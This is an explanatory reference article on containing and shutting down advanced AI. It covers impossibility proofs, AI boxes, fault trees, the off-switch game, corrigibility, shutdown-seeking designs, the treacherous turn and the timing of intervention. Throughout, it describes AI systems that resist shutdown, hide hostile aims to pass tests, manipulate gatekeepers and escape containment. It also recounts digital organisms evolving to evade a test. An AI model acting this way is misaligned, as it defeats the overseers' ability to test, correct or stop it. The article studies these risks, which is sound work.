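The theorem is about a single procedure that works for all programs, but people about to run a particular program only need to judge that one. A program that prints the date and stops, for example, is clearly harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before halting among all machines of a given size. No general procedure can identify them, and when the paper came out the problem was still unsolved even for machines with five internal states. An online collaboration solved it for that size in 2024 by working through the remaining machines. The work took years, which supports the paper's claim that such questions get hard very quickly, but people can still decide many instances of an undecidable problem.

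Operators can also use a cautious checker that sorts programs into safe, harmful and unknown, and run only the safe ones. The proof does not rule this out. A checker that rejected every program would never let a harmful one through, and it would fail only the half of the definition that requires harmless programs to run. An operator who read the Goldbach program would notice the harmful routine at the end and decline to run it, without having to settle Goldbach's conjecture. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will face an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. But operators can choose to err only by rejecting harmless programs, if they are willing to reject a lot of them.

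Step 3 further weakens the title's claim. It assumes that a calculation with no connection to the world can't hurt anyone, which is the idea behind an AI box. The proof therefore assumes that perfect isolation is safe, and rules out only a perfect filter.

The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite and a machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. This is a common reply to the proof, but it does not help much. Even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could carry out the check.

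The theorem also has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to the software on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point, noting that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that none will start a nuclear war, yet are reasonably confident that none will. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, whose behaviour would be much harder to predict. That seems right, but it is a judgement about learning machines, and they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle it.

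Alfonseca and colleagues called "such containment" impossible in the abstract of their 2016 draft of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and changed this to "total containment" in the published version. The narrower wording is closer to what they proved, which is that nobody can build a universal filter that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run. This matters for a self-improving AI because each generation is a new program that operators would have to verify or refuse to run. Engineers do prove properties of restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems. The researchers reply that these methods can't cope with a machine that takes the whole world as its input, and that people will want such a machine to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. That claim about what people will want leads to an argument that needs no computability theory.

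### The argument from usefulness

Chalmers's objection to the leakproof singularity applies to any AI box. A box that lets nothing out is safe but pointless, and any useful output gives the AI influence because people act on it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that a completely closed sandbox (an isolated computing environment) would be useful only for seeing whether the AI could break out.

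To get round the problem, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also considers sealing the AI off while it works, shutting it down, and only then reading what it has written. This would prevent a conversation in which the AI could adjust to its reader, but the AI might have written something that tricks its readers into restarting it outside the sandbox.

The argument is nearly a tautology, and it does not show how much influence a given channel allows. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only through the narrow channel of answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Yampolskiy has suggested restricting the answers to yes or no. Twenty such answers can still pick out one of 1,048,576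 possibilities, though the length of a message is a poor guide to its power. A false yes to "Is this vaccine safe for everyone?" could do more damage than a long answer to a trivial question.

Whether people can check the answer matters more. If an oracle claims to have found the factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to check. A program can likewise check a fully formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever or ill-intentioned its source. The oracle then has little room to mislead people about the result, although it can still choose which questions to answer well. But people would most want a superintelligence for questions whose answers are slow or dangerous to check, such as whether a new economic policy will work. An oracle's answers might also persuade its gatekeeper to let it out, a possibility that experimenters have tested with people.

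A self-improving AI is a particularly bad fit for an oracle's box. If its job is to help build the next model, its useful output is training methods and code, which its operators then run. The operators must again decide whether an unfamiliar program, which may itself be another AI, is safe.

### Several imperfect barriers

Several imperfect barriers might together be good enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision*, drew up a fault tree to examine this. Engineers use fault trees for systems such as nuclear power plants. They put the disaster at the top and work down through the events that could cause it, joining events with "and" where all must happen and with "or" where one is enough.

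At the top of their tree, catastrophe requires an AI that improves itself until it could take over the world and then uses this advantage unsafely. The AI gains the advantage only if such a takeoff is possible, somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts it, and containment fails. It uses the advantage unsafely only if people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. All six conditions have to hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe.

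Containment has two barriers: limits on the takeoff, which keep the AI from becoming superintelligent, and whatever holds the superintelligence if those limits fail. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if one barrier "or" the other fails, but in the next sentence they use "and", which means both must fail. Only "and" fits their definition, since a superintelligence that people still contain has not gained a decisive advantage.

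Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they considered most of them too uncertain. The numbers in this table are invented, including the 50% chance that the company building the AI is in a hurry.

| Condition | Average | Company in a hurry | Company with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Someone builds the seed AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
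| Limits on the takeoff fail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Containment of the superintelligence fails | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make its goals safe | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **All of them together** | **0.032** | **0.163** | **0.0006** |

Multiplying the averages gives a risk of about 3.2%. But the company is either in a hurry or not, and the average of the two cases is about 8.2%, more than two and a half times as high. Every individual average in the table is correct. The multiplication goes wrong because hurry makes all three safeguards fail together, so once one of them has failed, the others probably have too. A valid calculation would use the chance that each barrier fails *given that* the ones before it already have. (Reading "or" for "and" between the two barriers of containment would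 also raise the 3.2%, to about 11%.)

Besides hurry, another possible common cause is the AI's own capability. An AI capable enough to get past limits on its own improvement would probably also be better at getting out of a box and at hiding unsafe goals. If it was trying to get out, it might also look for the safeguard most likely to fail, which a broken valve in a power plant cannot do. Dependence between failures can also lower the combined risk. Barrett and Baum report the view that a seed AI built early would run on worse hardware, so it would improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but people would have less time to learn how to make its goals safe. Containment would then tend to hold when goal safety failed.

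The tree is still useful for showing which barriers exist and what they share, but it gives no reason to trust a small probability calculated by multiplying.

### Why an AI might let people switch it off

Once an AI can escape its containment, control depends on whether people can stop it and whether it will let them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the common claim that a computer can always be turned off: people identify the danger in time, can reach all the components involved, and can interrupt them without creating an even greater hazard. Even if all three hold, the AI may have a reason to interfere. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to say that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI doesn't need to fear death to resist shutdown, since almost any task goes better if the AI is still running.

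Russell and three colleagues looked for a way out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI whose only aim is to do what is good for a particular person, although it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that would be worth *U* to her, and it has three options:

- act at once, bypassing her, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
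- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or press the off switch.

If the AI decides alone, it picks the better of acting and doing nothing on its present information, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0), where E is the average over everything the AI considers possible. If it waits, and she knows *U* and chooses sensibly, she will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. In every possible case, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either alternative. The AI therefore never loses by letting her keep control of the switch, and it gains whenever it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

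Suppose the AI gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without her approval has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, so without her the AI would do nothing and get 0. If it waits for her decision, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI prefers 6 to 0, so it leaves the switch alone.

Now suppose that the person makes mistakes, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one with probability *e*. The value of waiting falls to 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, which is still positive as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. She has much less room for error once the AI becomes more confident:

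| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of deciding alone | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the AI is 99% confident that its action is right, a person who is wrong one time in forty is too unreliable for it to wait for her decision. If it is 100% confident, waiting has no benefit even if she never makes mistakes, and is worse than acting if she might. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

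They also model a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about *U*, the true value of the action, follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*, where *r* is how strongly the person's decision responds to *U* and *c* is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and she is responsive, and less when it has a strong opinion.

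Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. In their game, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. They warn that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

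A self-improving AI would probably learn more about people and become surer of what they want, so the benefit of deferring to them would shrink just as escape became feasible. An AI that is certain but wrong about what people want would also decide to ignore them, and a switch is supposed to protect people from that AI. This problem remains even if an AI that correctly knows what people want does no harm by ignoring their mistakes.

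*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges the result on different grounds. The proof resembles Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. That theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that an AI built to give extra weight to worst cases may rationally avoid information that could mislead it. A physical machine also has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

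An AI that values learning may still gain nothing by asking a human first if it could mishear the answer. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If a noisy line reverses one in eighty of her answers, asking first is no longer better.

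Neth also notes that nothing in how current language models work obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The off-switch game therefore gives little reason to expect today's models either to accept being switched off or to resist it. It is useful because it shows what would have to be true of an AI for uncertainty alone to keep it obedient.

### Corrigibility

A different approach is to ask for a corrigible AI, which would accept being stopped even when it was confident that the person stopping it was making a mistake. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* and examined several ways of achieving it. The abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2014), lists what a shutdown button should achieve. The AI should shut down safely when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent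 or cause the press. Any new system it builds, or new version of itself, should behave the same way.

Even the conditions about pressing the shutdown button are hard to satisfy. If finishing its task is worth 10 to an AI and being shut down is worth 0, the AI has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, the AI gains 2 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the right value changes whenever the task starts going better or worse.

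Armstrong had already worked on this problem in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. He observed that the AI would only have to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which would make defection only slightly harder for a superintelligence. He proposed making the AI indifferent to being shut down, with compensation that always matches what it would lose. But an AI that loses nothing when someone presses the shutdown button has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to leave it alone if it needs the parts for something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe indifference as the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve.

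For a self-improving AI, the condition about new systems is the most important one. A model that shuts down when told to, but has already built a successor that lacks this disposition, has only postponed the problem. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet all of their conditions, and left the problem "wide-open". *The shutdown problem* (2024), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, made the difficulty more precise with three theorems. They suggest that agents which satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Designers therefore need to drop at least one of those conditions.

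### An AI whose aim is to be shut down

Conitzer (2026) accepts that an AI will care about its own shutdown and proposes making shutdown its main goal. Useful work would be a second goal, which the AI pursues if it fails at the first. People would make the off switch hard enough to reach that an ordinary AI would soon give up and do the work. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would reach the switch and turn itself off.

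If this worked, it would show when an AI had become able to escape, which is otherwise not visible. A treacherous AI hides its strength, but one that aims to be shut down would reveal it at the first opportunity. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had proposed a similar tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson discuss an obvious objection, which they trace to Soares and colleagues, that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but they think this problem is not so serious.

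Conitzer describes several ways the idea could fail. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world so that the plan can't go wrong. An AI whose goal is to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is to be off may find a worse way to get there. The designers might also make the switch too hard to reach, leaving an AI that can't shut itself down but can manipulate the people it talks to.

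Other failures come from training. A language model that has learned to complete every objective might finish the secondary task before turning itself off, regardless of any instructions about speed. An AI may also appear to have the right goal during tests but turn out to have a different one elsewhere. Conitzer also considers an AI that helps similar AIs shut down because it reasons that they would then probably help it shut down too. He admits this sounds fanciful, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated a very capable AI's reasoning would be.

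Success could also cause problems. The AI might spend all its effort looking for the switch and do no useful work, though Conitzer expects that designers could make it give up soon. Or it might work well for years, until people depend on it for their survival, and then discover how to turn itself off.

He sets out what a proof that the scheme is safe would have to assume:

- for every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to reach the switch;
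- people will build an AI between those two levels, and finish testing it, before they build a stronger one;
- that AI will go straight to the switch and press it;
- people will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Conitzer presents it to show how much has to go right. The assumption about testing is especially doubtful for a self-improving AI, which might go from being too weak to reach the switch to being dangerous between one test and the next.

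The last assumption concerns how people respond to a shutdown. Suppose a company's most valuable model turns itself off. The engineers could study what it had learned to do and decide whether it is safe to continue. They could also make the switch harder to reach and restart the model within hours, while a competitor does the same. Conitzer worries about such a race because, if people respond to every shutdown this way, they will eventually be running a dangerous AI that can't reach the switch.

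## When to intervene: the arguments about timing

In Conitzer's scheme, a dangerous AI would reveal itself by pressing its own off switch. Without such a signal, people have to decide when to intervene. They have little evidence that they should stop the AI early on, when they still can. If they wait to learn more, the AI may become too capable, or have too many copies, for a stop to work. In the invented case of Heron, the company could easily have shut the model down on 4 March, but nobody had a reason to do so then. By June, when everyone had a reason, nobody could find all the copies.

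Waiting makes sense if the evidence improves faster than the chance of stopping the AI successfully declines. Bostrom's best-known argument is that the evidence may not improve at all, and Kokotajlo's is that the chance to act may run out much sooner than it seems.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom made his argument in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that a university reading reprints as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which AI systems take over the driving of trucks, cars and military vehicles. Occasionally one kills people by mistake. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build a smarter version, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AIs are safer, and the data support them. A research group then tests a "seed" AI, one that can improve itself, in a sandbox. It behaves well, and behaves better as it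 becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a long record of false alarms, a clear trend, several large industries and excellent test results. The researchers let the AI out, with fatal results.

The people in the story read their data correctly. As Bostrom puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". An AI with hostile aims that is too weak to win does best by cooperating, because people who saw its aims would shut it down or change it. As it gets smarter, it understands this better and behaves better, so its record looks the same as a harmless AI's. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has a reason to cooperate, and it attacks without warning.

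Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes a shorter version in which Bostrom says that friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to behave nicely in a box. So we can't tell them apart by watching them there. Suppose we test 100 AI models for safety. Ninety are harmless and pass every test. Five are hostile and careless, and fail any given test half the time. The other five are hostile and careful, and always pass. Ten tests will almost certainly expose all the careless ones, since each has only a one in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. Five of the remaining 95 models, or 5.3%, are then hostile, and further tests would not lower that percentage.

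Bostrom also describes versions in which the AI lets engineers shut it down instead of biding its time. It may not care whether it survives if it expects its makers to give the next system similar goals. It could then malfunction in some reassuring way that teaches the engineers a false lesson and makes them trust its successor more. In that case, a failed test could mislead people as badly as a passed one.

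In another version, the AI doesn't deceive anyone at first. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy starts by giving helpful answers and earning money. Eventually it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. If it can't yet overpower people, it hides the idea until it can. This version is harder for the operators than the usual one because the AI's early cooperation is sincere, and even a perfect lie detector would find nothing until the AI had the idea.

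The argument does not show that any particular AI is hostile. The example assumes that ten models are hostile, and someone who thinks careful, hostile AIs are very rare can stay fairly relaxed after good test results. Even if good behaviour in the box is no evidence against hostility, the claim that an AI is hostile can still be tested in other ways. People can read the reasoning that a model writes down, study its internal computations, or watch what it does when it wrongly believes that nobody is looking. A more capable AI could probably defeat some of these methods too, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

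### Whether weaker systems would slip first

A treacherous AI needs aims that conflict with its makers', an understanding that people are testing it, and enough self-control never to reveal those aims. The usual reply to Bostrom is that no system will acquire all three at once. If abilities grow gradually, there should be a period when an AI has conflicting aims but hides them badly. Its makers would catch it and get a warning shot while they could still stop it.

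Something like this happened about twenty years before Muehlhauser wrote about it. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. For one experiment, he wanted to prevent mutations from speeding up their replication. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they seemed dead during the test and replicated quickly outside it.

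Ofria then randomised the test inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

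Both sides can use this story. Ofria caught the organisms because they were too simple to hide the effects of what they were doing. But his first repair led to a subtler way of passing the test. The organisms had no plans and understood nothing, but he kept whatever passed, regardless of how. The repair that worked relied on watching what the organisms did outside the test, and people who box a dangerous AI are trying to prevent it from acting outside the box. Ofria could also fail twice safely, since a fast-replicating organism harmed nothing except his experiment.

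AI companies have a further problem because they usually retrain a misbehaving model instead of deleting it. Suppose that engineers retrain the five careless models from the earlier example, and that three become harmless while two only learn to pass the tests. Seven of the hundred models are now hostile, down from ten, but deleting the careless ones would have left only five. All seven pass every test, so an engineer who looked only at the scores would think the problem was solved. A later section covers experiments on whether retraining real models more often removes bad behaviour or hides it.

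Early slips therefore help only if people find out what caused them and take seriously that a repair may have hidden the problem. The engineers in Bostrom's story had decades of accidents to learn from, but they grew more confident after each one because they found a fix that worked. A self-improving AI might also pass through its clumsy stage between two rounds of tests.

### A point of no return before any escape

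Good evidence is of little use if it arrives after the last chance to act. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that this chance may end years before AIs hold any political power. He defines the point of no return as the day people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This is broader than losing control of one system, because an AI's operators may still be able to switch it off when doing so would no longer change much.

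In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still in its box. Nobody knows how to give it safe aims, and other developers will have their own versions before anyone can convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only the boxed AI, which is just as unsafe, is strong enough to oppose them. The AIs may take years to conquer the world, but nobody can prevent it any more.

His other examples don't require a superhuman AI. In one, many weak and narrow AIs work throughout the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than safety research does. They earn so much money that politicians will not slow them down. In the other, AI is good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made public debate so tribal that no one can get companies or governments to pay attention to the risk.

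An AI that stays in its box is the most troubling case for operators who plan to act when their AI escapes. They might carry out that plan perfectly and still miss the last chance to prevent a disaster, because the AI never gets out and no alarm goes off.

The argument also implies that different actions have different deadlines. An engineer can cut the power in minutes, but a company may need months to change how it trains its next model, and governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty. Suppose the point of no return would come in June 2030 if nobody did anything. Negotiations for a treaty that takes three years to agree would have to start by June 2027, while an engineer could still cut the power on the last day. Measures that bind every developer tend to be the slowest, so their deadlines pass first. People who wait for an escape before acting will probably have only emergency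 measures left.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence may decline over several years, and that this may already have begun. If so, it would be more useful to estimate how much influence is lost with each month of delay than to look for a date. His examples also rest on judgements about what is politically possible, which are much harder to check than whether a shutdown command works. A group that wrongly decided it had passed the point of no return might stop trying, which would also be a serious mistake. Kokotajlo himself has not given up, and on a Lawfare podcast he presented *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal for delaying superintelligence.

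### A small model of stopping now or waiting

A simple model, devised for this reference with invented numbers, can show how these considerations trade off. A company thinks its AI is hostile with probability *p*. An attempt to stop the AI causes a loss of *C* = 1 in work, even if the AI is not hostile or the attempt fails. An uncontained hostile AI causes a loss of *L* = 1,000. If the company tries to stop the AI now, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it waits, a test will show with certainty whether the AI is hostile, but the AI will have grown stronger, and an attempt to stop it will succeed with probability only 0.45.

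Compared with doing nothing, the two choices are worth:

- stop now: 0.9*pL* − *C*
- wait, and stop only if the test shows that the AI is hostile: *p*(0.45*L* − *C*)

Stopping now is better when *p* > *C* / ((0.9 − 0.45)*L* + *C*), which is 1/451, or about 0.22%.

| Chance that the AI is hostile | Value of stopping now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 4.49 | Stop now |
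| 0.22% | about 1 | about 1 | Equal |
| 0.1% | −0.1 | 0.449 | Wait |

With these numbers, the company should stop the AI if it sees a 1% chance that the AI is dangerous. At 0.1%, waiting is better, because an AI stopped at that point would almost always be harmless. Between about 0.11% and 0.22%, stopping now is better than never stopping, but waiting for the test is better still.

The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

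| Change to the model | Stop now if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22% |
| A later stop still works with probability 0.85 | 2.0% |
| The test misses half of all hostile AIs | 0.15% |
| In 80% of cases, a rival causes the same loss even if the stop works | 1.1% |
| The loss is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000 | 0.0002% |

How quickly the chance of a successful stop declines matters a great deal. That rate depends partly on how long people take to notice trouble and respond, which can be measured from the incidents of 2026.

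The least realistic assumption is that the test is perfect. An AI capable of a treacherous turn would pass most tests, and if it passed all of them, waiting would have no value and the threshold would fall to 0.11%. Real tests also raise false alarms, so the company would stop some harmless AIs even after waiting.

The model also leaves out how the AI might react. It treats a failed attempt to stop the AI as no worse than no attempt, but an AI that notices the attempt might copy itself or attack sooner than planned. In *Colossus*, the leaders cut the link between the two computers, which responded with a missile attack. An AI like the one in the off-switch game would let its operators stop it, but they may not know whether theirs is like that. An AI that can predict what evidence would make people stop it can also avoid producing that evidence.

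Stopping is worth less if rivals carry on. In the table's version of this case, stopping at *p* = 1% is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.89, so waiting is slightly better, whereas the original numbers clearly favored stopping. But if the rivals would stop too, perhaps because they saw why the first company did, the original numbers apply again.

If *L* is very large, the company would have to stop almost any AI, however well the tests went. Suppose the loss is a million times the cost of stopping. The company should then stop on a suspicion of about one in 450,000, and no available test could bring a reasonable person's estimate that low. People who count the loss of all future generations easily get a ratio this large. But *L* matters only relative to *C*, so someone who thinks that delay is very harmful will get a much higher threshold.

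### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay does great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with safe aims might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The working paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now.

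His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If ageing stopped and people died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

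Few people face that all-or-nothing choice, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. He assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a constant rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying now, which he sets at 1/40, and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

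or immediately if that is not positive. Put simply, people should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths destroys. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for discussion gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
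|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The waits are longest when safety work is slow but still worthwhile. Fast work soon lowers the risk enough to launch, and if the work is very slow, waiting achieves little. When risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies launching while the chance that the AI kills everyone is still about 19%.

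Bostrom's more detailed model, the one that bears on when to intervene, divides the wait into two periods. The first is the time before anyone has an AI capable enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the second is a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study it and use its help. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

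In Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, then 25% a year for one year, and then only 5% or 10% a year. About 30% of the risk is gone after the first 3.6 months, and about half after 1.3 years. At 5% a year, another five years would lower it only from 52% to 40% of its initial level. The best pause often lasts 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the assumed rates drop. Bostrom has good reasons to expect the fastest progress at the start, but no data on how fast it would be, so the exact lengths mean little.

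Bostrom's timing for the pause carries a risk of escape, because an AI at that stage might already be able to get out of its box, and researchers would be probing it, running it and asking for its help. Pausing deployment doesn't remove that danger. If the AI is also doing the company's research, it may keep improving during the pause unless the company stops that work too. He notes that a real launch may be gradual rather than a single event, and a company that already relies on AI for its research is partway through it. But researchers who stop much earlier would have to study weaker systems that may not share the dangerous system's faults.

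He also adds safety tests to the model, so that the developers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3.0 years into the pause and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. But the model assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 80% of the time. Bostrom's own 2014 argument implies that the most dangerous systems would pass. The model leaves out this problem, so it probably makes testing look more useful than it would be with a scheming AI.

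He does list many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Work may move to less careful developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead. Companies did pause some work in 2026, as described in a later section.

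The mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out all future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects Bostrom to deny making a recommendation, but holds him responsible for choosing which calculations to publish first.

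In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader raised a similar objection, that the calculation leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more complicated ethics and is worth examining separately. A later commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another reader defended the person-affecting view as close to what most people care about, namely themselves, their families and their friends.

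Häggström's objection about future people is strong, and Bostrom's paper gives it some support. Bostrom cites his own 2003 work, which found that very long delays can be worthwhile on a view that counts future generations, if they reduce the risk of extinction. He also writes in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people who die, which shows how odd the life-expectancy measure can be. By that measure, a 96% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 96% of people, and the simplest calculation accepts both in exchange for the survivors' longer lives.

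The model also overstates deaths during a short pause by a factor of about three. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die during a one-year pause, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. The average death rate among people alive today rises to the model's rate over decades, as the young grow old.

This affects the small model above. If stopping an AI means a year's delay, and that delay does 2.5% as much harm as a catastrophe would, then *L* is about 40 times *C*, and the company should stop now only if the AI's chance of being hostile is above 5.3%. With the actual death rate, the threshold is about 1.7%. So even on a view that ignores future generations and treats delay as very harmful, it can be right to stop an AI that is probably harmless.

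### Sabotage by rivals

All of this assumes that the people who run the AI decide when to stop it. They may decide badly, especially if they are in a race, and a rival government may not want to wait for them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will sabotage any rival's project that threatens to give it sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. It would have to act before self-improvement runs away, because afterwards the project might be too strong to sabotage. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to race.

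The main objection is that this invites escalation. A government under attack may not be able to tell limited sabotage from the start of a war, and it may respond by hiding or fortifying its data centres, which would leave its rivals more nervous and less well informed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities. That might reduce deaths, but a government would still have to judge when a rival was close to a runaway, and progress in AI research isn't visible the way a missile launch is. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Mistakes would also do serious harm. If the risk of war increases the harm of a stop from 1 to 100 in the small model, acting at once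 is better than waiting only when the AI's chance of being hostile is above 18%.

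## Experiments with gatekeepers, persuasion and AI models

Any calculation about when to stop an AI assumes that the people who decide to stop it will do so, but an AI that can talk to them may change their minds. Experimenters first studied this by having a person play the AI, and later by having real AI systems try to persuade people.

### The AI-box game

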